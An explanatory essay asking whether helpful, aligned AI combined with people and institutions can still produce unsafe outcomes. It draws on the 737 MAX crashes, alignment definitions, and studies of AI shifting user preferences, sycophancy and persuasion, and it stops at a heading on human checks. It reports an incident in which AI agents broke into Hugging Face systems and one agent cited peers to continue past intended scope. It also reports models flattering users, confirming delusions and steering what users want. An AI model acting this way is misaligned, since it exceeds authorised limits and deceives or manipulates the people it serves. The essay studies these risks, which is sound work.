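# Can Helpful AI and Humans Together Produce Safe Outcomes?

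## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Most worry about advanced AI is that this research will fail and a system will pursue a goal of its own at people's expense. A smaller literature covers what happens if it succeeds. Even when an AI sincerely tries to help, the outcome also depends on the people who use it, the firms that sell it and the authorities that regulate it. The claim examined here is that the AI and these groups can together produce a disaster even if the AI never turns against anyone. Some who make this claim also say that nobody can predict when this will happen.

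The *principal* is the person, company or public body that an AI acts for. An *aligned AI* tries to do what its principal wants ("friendly AI" is the older name for a similar, usually more demanding idea). The *human–AI system* consists of the AI, the people who use or check it, and the institutions around them. An *unsafe outcome* is severe harm or a lasting loss of human control over important decisions, regardless of who or what caused it. This definition covers slow losses as well as sudden ones, including the gradual disempowerment that some researchers fear, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

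### The 737 MAX crashes

Some writers on AI safety illustrate the claim with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that was not an AI. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high "angle of attack". MCAS countered that tendency. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reading of the angle of attack passed a threshold. If the pilots trimmed the nose up again and the reading stayed high, the software issued another command after five seconds.

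On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one. Over six minutes, the stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar false reading, and 157 people died.

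MCAS worked on both flights in the narrow sense that it lowered the nose when it received a high reading, as its designers intended. The failures were outside MCAS. The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the Lion Air sensor was a replacement, misaligned by about 21 degrees, and that the engineer who fitted it had not recorded the values from the installation test. Boeing's manuals and training did not mention MCAS. An alert that should have warned of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on that aircraft. The first officer was slow to find the right checklist.

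Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement and correct it at once, so it classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Because a "major" hazard did not require more than one sensor, the mistaken assumption about pilots allowed a design in which a single faulty sensor could trigger the software. The committee told the victims' families that the assumptions, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The final report listed nine contributing factors. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarizes the report as concluding that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash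 needed the other factors too.

On the previous flight, a different crew flew the same aircraft, with the same software and the same false sensor reading, and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the observer seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain switched off the electric trim and had the aircraft trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain then left the trim problem out of his written report, which made it harder for the engineers in Jakarta to find the cause.

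Between the two crashes, US regulators told pilots to switch off the electric trim after such a failure and leave it off. According to the NTSB's description of the flight data, the Ethiopian crew apparently did switch it off, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the trim was on again about half a minute before impact. Investigators still disagree about parts of this case. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports the Ethiopian finding that repeated MCAS commands following a false reading were the most probable cause. The NTSB later commented that a bird had most likely struck the sensor, and that Boeing had informed all operators about MCAS four months before the crash.

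The MCAS crashes cannot show that an intelligent and well-meaning AI would do as badly. MCAS followed a fixed rule and had no grasp of what anyone wanted, while a capable AI in its place might have compared the two sensors and ignored the bad one. One could also object that Boeing would never have wanted the nose pushed down on a false reading, so the aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, was not aligned with anyone's wishes. That seems right, but it largely concedes that the safety of those flights depended on the aircraft together with its crew, mechanics and certifiers, and that inspecting the software alone could not have settled whether they were safe.

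### What "aligned" means

Much of the debate starts from a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment" and contrasted an AI that has it with one at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that wants a future full of paperclips.

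Christiano's model of an aligned AI is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction. She may know too little about the world to notice that an action has a bad side effect, or too little about the boss to realize that the side effect is bad. She may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of this makes her less aligned in Christiano's sense, because the word describes her motives, not her knowledge or ability. If an AI buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges, the AI is still aligned. A similar mistake in running a power grid or a vaccine programme could be dangerous, so an aligned AI is not safe by definition.

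Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to a machine-learning system, and he thinks "what the operator wants" is even more troublesome than "trying".

Other writers define alignment differently, which explains some of the disagreement about whether alignment is enough. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines it as the extent to which an AI acts as its *developer* intended. The choice of principal, the party an AI serves, can matter a great deal. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained to be as helpful as possible to users and only afterwards trained to be harmless. When a tester with access to the intermediate version posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. That version was in some sense more aligned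 with its user and less aligned with its developer. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal problem" for cases where the principal is itself the danger, so better alignment makes matters worse.

Some writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety organization, also uses "alignment" much more broadly, to mean the whole task of developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good results. If "aligned" means "leads to good results", then an aligned AI cannot lead to bad ones. But that is true only by definition, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to deploy a particular AI.

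Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that if every harmful result counts as evidence of misalignment, misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that no observation could refute. He imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the invention would have counted as aligned. If transformers later did severe damage to society, a test based on consequences would classify the system as misaligned decades after it acted. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known when acting, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way, against a target fixed beforehand. The claim that aligned AI can contribute to disaster is meaningful only if alignment is defined in this way, and Christiano's definition is the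 clearest available.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed sorting AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, a scheme that Guest and colleagues adopt. In an accident, an AI acts in a way that nobody intended. In misuse, someone uses the AI for a harmful purpose, such as learning to build a biological weapon. Structural risks come from how AI shapes the wider, often competitive, environment in which people use it, and they can arise without a malfunction or a malicious user.

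Alignment helps with the first two kinds of risk. An AI that is aligned with its developer is less likely to pursue goals that no one would want, and more likely to refuse a user who asks for help with a weapon. Its effect on structural risk is less clear. Guest and colleagues set that kind of risk aside, although they expect much of their analysis to carry over. One of their arguments still comes close to describing a structural risk. They describe a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but still too risky for everyone else. The developer bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong. Economists would call the rest an externality, an effect of a choice on people who had no part in it. The developer need not be malicious for this to happen, and the improvement in alignment is real.

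Some events fit more than one category. The 737 MAX crashes were accidents because nobody wanted them, but US certification guidance had allowed Boeing to make its assumptions about pilots, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. An inquiry that examined only the faulty sensor would have missed the guidance and the assumptions.

Misaligned behaviour is a separate issue. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the attack as a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes output in which one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". OpenAI had not wanted the attack, so an AI that did what its principal wanted would not have carried it out. The incident is good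 evidence that alignment remains unsolved, but it shows little about what would happen if alignment were solved. The remark about peers may be an exception, because it suggests that agents in a group can behave in ways that one agent alone would not.

### The argument in premises

Proponents seldom set their reasoning out formally, but most versions fit the following pattern:

1. An AI is aligned with some target, for example the wishes of its principal.
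2. Outcomes depend on the AI, the people and the institutions together.
3. People and institutions change in response to the AI.
4. Nobody can foresee those changes well enough to rule out an unsafe outcome.

Großmann grants the opening premise for the sake of argument, though he thinks it assumes too much. He argues that human intentions and values differ between people and change over time, so they do not define a single target. He also argues that, even given a target, no general method can certify that a complex AI will meet it under all the conditions of open-ended use. The results he relies on concern the worst case, and he accepts that narrow, well-specified aims are achievable.

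The Lion Air case makes it hard to deny that outcomes depend on everyone together. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch built a broader argument on that idea. He argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its safety depends on the human environment it enters. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build an unsafe AI. Tools for understanding the insides of a model also help companies develop the next model faster, which may worsen a race between them. An AI that tells the truth will also tell it to someone with a dangerous project. Critch concluded that researchers need what he called a social model, an explicit picture of who will receive their work and what those people will do with it. One reader replied that research on obedience may still lower the risk on balance, if AI that obeys nobody is the greater danger. The reply seems fair. It doesn't refute Critch's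 point that the benefit depends on facts about people, but researchers can accept that point and continue the research.

To illustrate how people and institutions change in response to AI, Großmann cites 2018 work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing. Software sends more police to a district, the police there observe more crime, and the new observations lead the software to send still more police. This loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they are. Großmann adds that an AI may also alter the preferences by which people will later judge it. Neither effect requires the AI to have a hidden aim.

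The argument depends mostly on the premise about foresight, which is the one critics should attack. Großmann defends it by pointing to thresholds and feedback in complex societies, where a small change can have a large effect. One objection appeals to the AI's own helpfulness. Christiano expects an aligned AI to try to follow its principal's wishes about when to clarify preferences, too, weighing the importance of a decision against the annoyance of being asked. Such an AI could presumably also warn its principal about side effects and avoid irreversible steps. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital currency, was not reassured when he discussed the definition with Christiano in 2018. He argued that recognizing a step as irreversible or high in impact already requires knowing a good deal about what matters, and that people's own judgement may fail in unfamiliar situations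 (he calls such failures human safety problems).

The other objection appeals to institutions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, whose effects reach the world through people and organizations. Those people and organizations could slow a harmful change and correct it. Großmann agrees that AI's effects arrive this way, but replies that institutions adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and that their adaptations create risks of their own. He does not show that the harmful adaptations outpace the corrective ones. In aviation, for example, people found and published the causes of the two crashes, though only after 346 deaths.

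### Three conclusions of different strength

From these premises writers draw conclusions that are easily confused:

- Alignment does not guarantee safety.
- The risk of an unsafe outcome is substantial even with aligned AI.
- An unsafe outcome is certain.

The premises support the modest conclusion almost trivially, since the premise about foresight nearly states it. They are not enough to establish the claim about substantial risk. Unforeseen changes could be dangerous or could matter little, so a proponent has to add some reason to think they tend to be harmful, perhaps competitive pressure or the difficulty of reversing some losses of control.

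Certainty is much harder to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an unsafe outcome is 1 percent every year. The probability of at least one such outcome within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is about 63 percent after a century and approaches 100 percent as time goes on. But if people learn and the yearly chance halves every year, the total probability never rises above about 2 percent. Anyone who claims that an unsafe outcome is certain must therefore show that people cannot reduce the danger fast enough, and unpredictability alone does not show that.

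Hardly anyone says outright that alignment is all that safety requires. MIRI comes closest in this debate when it says that the only reasonable response to the danger of extinction is to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann quotes this statement as his main target and takes it to mean that development could safely resume afterwards. If MIRI means alignment in its broad sense, however, a solution would already include good results, and much of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Christiano's narrow definition makes the question a substantive one, but he does not claim that alignment is enough for safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he discusses his estimate of about 10 percent for the risk from misalignment and stresses that it leaves out most of what people normally worry about with AI.

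Großmann's own thesis is mainly the modest one, that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next: a clear target does not ensure an aligned system, aligned systems can form a harmful group, and a well-behaved group can still do damage once it meets human institutions and their incentives. This is a question of composition, that is, whether a property of each part also holds for the whole. He concedes that the experiments he cites on groups of AI agents do not establish that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with. He still considers alignment an important way to control risk, but he worries that waiting for a complete solution will delay other measures. In places he goes further and says emergent risks are likely to become a major source of harm. His mechanisms and examples show how such harm could arise but give little idea of how often. He also considers the objection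 that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect, and answers that nobody can identify the catastrophic risks in advance. That answer again depends on the premise about foresight.

Dai and Critch think the risk is substantial. Dai called it crucial and urgent to help people understand their values and defend them against manipulation. He objected that Christiano's definition moved this problem out of "alignment" and made it look less important. Critch wrote in 2020 that giving everybody an AI aligned with its user would not automatically make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to outcomes not caused by the misalignment of individual systems. This estimate is the considered judgement of someone who has worked on the question for years, but he did not derive it from data.

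Certainty has few defenders. Forrest Landry, a philosopher who argues that nobody can keep sufficiently advanced AI safe indefinitely, comes closest.

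## When the AI changes what its user wants

The smallest human–AI system is one person with one AI. Even there, the AI may change the want it is trying to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food, and it is unclear which instruction an aligned assistant should follow. In a more troubling version, the assistant learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her until she stops worrying and is sincerely content with a bad diet.

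The loop has four steps:

1. The user states a want.
2. The AI serves it.
3. The result changes what the user believes or wants.
4. The AI serves the changed want, and the user approves.

The loop can be harmless, since good teachers also change what their pupils want. It becomes dangerous when the third step goes wrong, because by then the person who would have objected no longer objects.

Großmann calls such a change in people's standards "performative target shift", after performative prediction, the study of predictions that affect what they predict. He suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more accepting of AI agency. If so, people would come to rate an assistant that made decisions without asking as better aligned than they did at launch, even though its behaviour had not changed.

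### Human safety problems

Wei Dai approaches the third step through a known weakness in machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may fail on photographs from an unfamiliar setting, and a small, deliberate change to an image (an "adversarial example") can make it mistake one object for another. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such failures. People acquired their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and he thinks that outside that range the reactions may be close to random. He calls these failures human safety problems. He suspects that they are widespread, and that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations and often badly all around it.

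Dai then asks how to stop an aligned AI from corrupting human values by accident. It might give people so much power, or such strange new options, that their moral development cannot keep up. It might invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as is already true to a degree of video games and social media. It might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument at a user's request. Even trying to find out what someone most wants is risky, because an AI that searches thousands of options for the one a person likes best will tend to find options the person likes by mistake, if there are any. Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he worries that AI will speed up the technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.

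He imagines a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures live in other copies? Most people probably have no settled intuition about these questions, so gut feeling may be of little help. Leaving the game on is not a safe default, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

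One researcher who replied to Dai thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unfamiliar. The researcher argued that such reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, and pointed to Nazism and cults as cases where mere humans exploited other people's judgement.

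Another reader asked why a very intelligent AI that shared its user's values, including the user's dislike of being corrupted, wouldn't see the problem and avoid it. Dai answered that some users do not care about the problem, and their AI might not either. Dai also argued that even a careful AI would face choices it could not settle without consulting its user, and that asking might itself corrupt the user. A very cautious AI would often do nothing or choose badly, while a less cautious one might corrupt the user despite trying hard not to. This argument seems right for a question like the one about the game, but it is much less plausible for most of what people ask an assistant. Dai does not estimate how common the hard cases would be.

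A later commenter raised a more basic difficulty: ethical systems disagree about which changes are corruption and which are improvement. Suppose a devout user loses her faith after months of discussion with an AI. Her congregation will see this as corruption, while her atheist brother will see it as improvement. The commenter added that comparing people's values with what they would have valued without AI won't settle the matter, because the latter becomes ever harder to work out as people and AIs live together for longer.

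This objection counts against any attempt to define corruption neutrally. Dai's best answer is that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. If someone acquired a value because a cosmic ray struck her brain, she has less reason to keep it than a value with a long philosophical justification. Many cases between these two are disputed. But the problem remains despite the objection, because the AI will influence its user whether or not people agree on which influences are good. The objection is also weaker when the user goes wrong by her own standards, for example by acting on a false belief.

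### A reward function that the AI can influence

Carroll and colleagues modeled the loop mathematically. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an AI moves through a series of states by taking actions, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The AI tries to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that has the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the user's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's actions can change θ. The total reward is then a sum of terms R<sub>θ</sub>(state, action, next state), and someone has to decide which θ to use in each term. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ that the user could reach.

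In their simplest example, an AI can either show its user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first hates the idea and scores each showing at −100, but one showing turns him into a believer who scores each further showing at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the AI plans for three days. By Bob's original scores, three daily showings are worth 3 × (−100) = −300, so the AI should do nothing, but by his later scores they are worth 3 × 100 = +300, so it should show him the material every day.

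If Bob judges each day as he is on that day, which may seem fairer, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and the AI should still convert him. Over *H* days the sum is 100(*H* − 2), so conversion is worthwhile from the third day onwards, and more so the further ahead the AI plans. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Shortening the planning horizon isn't a reliable fix. Clickbait, for instance, wins attention at once and loses trust later, so only an AI that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

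Most readers will side with the earlier Bob, but a rule that always does so can also cause harm. If Bob already believes in the conspiracies when the AI first learns his wants, an AI following the rule would keep him a believer, and convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Someone who dreads exercise at first and is later glad of it could have exactly the same numbers as Bob. The numbers therefore can't be used to tell corruption from growth, which is a formal version of the commenter's objection.

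Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate definitions of what an aligned AI should maximize. The third column applies each definition to the three-day example, assuming Bob does not yet believe at the start.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Convert him | Makes it worthwhile to turn users into people who are easier to please |
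| Final reward | The user at the end | Convert him | Ignores what the earlier user wanted |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Do nothing | Locks in early views, and can leave the later user miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as he would have developed without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided the AI leaves his natural development unchanged | Do nothing | May allow little beyond inaction |
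| Myopic reward | The user now, one step at a time | Do nothing | Limits what the AI can do, and still allows manipulation that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Requires a contestable value judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every state the user could reach, none of which may rate the AI's policy below inaction | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

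All eight definitions have flaws. Some encourage influence that people would probably reject, while others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing useful. Carroll and colleagues do not claim to have proved that a better definition is impossible, and their toy examples show that failures exist but not how frequent they are. Even so, better knowledge of the user would not remove the difficulty, because they already assume that the AI knows exactly how the user's wants would change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose wants should count.

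Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. An answer that flatters the rater or hides an awkward fact can then score well.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A small model filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks. A conversation might distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead to actions that do not fit the user's values. Transcripts seldom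 show what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these harms.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three at that level, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018 percent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software (below 1 percent).

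These figures are rough. More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human grader's, but the scale has only four levels, and by this measure "mild" and "moderate" count as agreeing. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, not what people did afterwards, so they think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

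Some of the findings look like a training fault. In the worst cases of reality distortion, users described persecution by colleagues or intelligence agencies, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often it endorsed what the user already suspected, and the user built a larger story on the endorsement. Anthropic presumably did not want this, and a frightened person who asks "am I crazy?" presumably wants a true answer.

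The romantic messages are closer to the case that worries Dai. Users asked what to write to a partner or an ex, and Claude supplied the exact wording, in some cases with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait. Some users sent the text and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Claude had done what they asked. Even if they really wanted a message that sounded like themselves and Claude misjudged this, that mistake wouldn't make it unaligned on Christiano's definition. We can't tell from a transcript whether Claude was "trying" to help in his sense, so this is at best a plausible example of an aligned AI doing harm.

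The users' ratings fit the fourth step of the loop. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where the transcript showed actual harm to the user's actions or value judgements, which often meant that the user expressed regret. People seem able to complain about a message they regret sending, but someone who believes something false has no reason to complain about it. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

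Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training favours harmful ones. They wrote 360 prompts to provoke harmful answers, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and used the scoring model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to be harmful as the replies in general. This suggests that the scoring model neither encouraged harmful answers from Claude nor did much to discourage them.

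### Experiments with flattering assistants

The clearest example of a training fault is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and later named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, so the model was misaligned with its developer. But users' approval had helped to produce it, apparently because they liked flattery when they judged one answer at a time. The withdrawal also supports the view that institutions can correct mistakes, though this flattery was blatant enough for the public to notice at once.

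Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

In one of two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the AI about as sycophantic as commercial models and another version less so. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. One possible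 explanation, the researchers suggest, is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. They recorded people's intentions immediately after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether those people went on to apologize less.

Comparing a flattering AI with a frank one doesn't show whether the flattering one is worse than no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also included people who had no chat. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they leaned, then either chatted with an ordinary AI or a more sycophantic one, or had no chat, and then made their choice.

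The ordinary AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings and brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When the researchers turned the sycophancy up, this effect shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had not chatted. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the opposite. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary AI also made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI supplied enough information to outweigh its sycophancy.

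This is good evidence against the idea that a flattering assistant must drive its users to extremes. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because each user had a single chat about a task that didn't put their self-image or marriage at stake. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, where the user hears only one side and the AI has few independent facts to add. That may explain much of the difference between the two results.

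*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates repeated exchanges between a chatbot and users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even these users can become confident of something false. Users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic fell into such spirals much less often, because they could learn how far to discount its answers. Some risk remained, and it was generally higher than with a bot whose errors were unrelated to the user's opinions. The simulation does not show how often this happens to real people, but it suggests that people need not be unusually gullible to be misled this way, and that a warning would help but would not be enough.

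Whether competition will make assistants more flattering depends on what users like, and experiments on this seem to conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas those of Cheng and colleagues preferred flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. Its participants rated an "objective" assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one, and trusted it less than the ordinary assistant. They did not rate the ordinary assistant significantly differently from the sycophantic ones. Perhaps, then, users gain little from more flattery than they already get but penalize a developer who removes it. Companies would then have no reason to add flattery, but some reason to keep the current amount. Keeping it also hurts learners. In *Invisible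 Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot led novices to abandon more of their wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one did.

### Persuasion on someone else's behalf

Dai's second question is about deliberate influence. If many people have AIs, each has an incentive to use one to change other people's values to suit themselves. Dai expects attack to be easier than defence. The attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new view, but a defending AI must distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. A person could cut off all outside contact, but would then lose the discussion that moral development depends on.

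*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

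Speed and volume seem to account for the advantage. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but the gap closed only when the AI was slowed down and its messages were shortened to human length. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did.

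When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to fundamentally change anyone's values. The study did not test talking to a persuasive AI every day for a year, which would be closer to Dai's fear.

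The AI did what the researchers told it to, so the study isn't evidence of a training fault. In this respect the AI was aligned with its principals, the researchers, while changing the opinions of other people. The experiment therefore supports Dai's concern about AIs that serve others. It doesn't show that an assistant trying to help its own user would change the user's values by accident, although the same large number of plausible claims could presumably have that effect if a user asked for arguments on a moral question.

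### Considered wants and paternalism

A natural reply is that the AI should serve what its user wants on reflection rather than on impulse. Alice's assistant would then help her stay healthy, and Claude would ask a heartbroken user to sleep on the message before sending it. This would address many of the harms above, especially those people come to regret.

It is less clear that reflection always improves a want. One reader told Dai that he had it backwards, because reflection is the unsafe part and gut feeling is the check on it. A person's grand theory of society may imply that a whole class of people should be killed, while his gut feeling is that this is wrong. Dai replied that gut feeling is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and later suggested using reflection and gut feeling as checks on each other. The users who wished they had trusted their intuition over Claude's script are weak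 evidence in favour of gut feeling. A considered want should probably be one that survives both checks, given accurate information and some time to think.

The user may also reflect with the AI's help, but then the AI can influence the reflection too, and the loop starts again. To avoid this, one could ask what the user would conclude in some ideal setting, free from pressure and manipulation. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged reward, and somebody has to choose the setting. Even a good choice can backfire. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. Großmann considers a related proposal, to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, and finds it more plausible than the search for one correct set of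 values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Another objection is paternalism. If an AI may overrule what I say I want because it knows what I would want on reflection, it may overrule me about anything. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that an AI may disempower users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. They make an exception, which most people would accept, for users in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

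The charge is fair against an AI that secretly steers its user or refuses to obey, but weak against one that declines to flatter. Telling someone that his evidence of a conspiracy is weak leaves him free to keep believing in it. Alice's case is also milder than it looks, because she made the rule against fast food herself. Her assistant could remind her of it, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the food if she says yes. This would respect what she wants now without ignoring what she wanted earlier, though it would annoy her somewhat.

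A reminder would not help Bob once he has become a believer. He would confirm his new want every time, and the AI could then only go along with him or try to change him against his will. The AI has to protect him earlier, while he can still say no, so it should not begin to change him in ways he would currently reject. This rule would sometimes prevent a change that people would later have been grateful for, such as the taste for exercise. I would accept that for conspiracy theories and not for exercise, but that is itself a judgement about which changes are good, and the AI cannot infer it from Bob's wants.

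## When people rely on the AI they are meant to check

An AI that doesn't change what its user wants can still change how carefully the user checks its work. Many organisations rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. For example, a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product, or a doctor rechecks a scan that software has labelled normal. The check works only if the person examines the output, recognises any error and can correct it in time. Boeing assumed that pilots would do all of this when MCAS misfired.

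### The arithmetic of a human check

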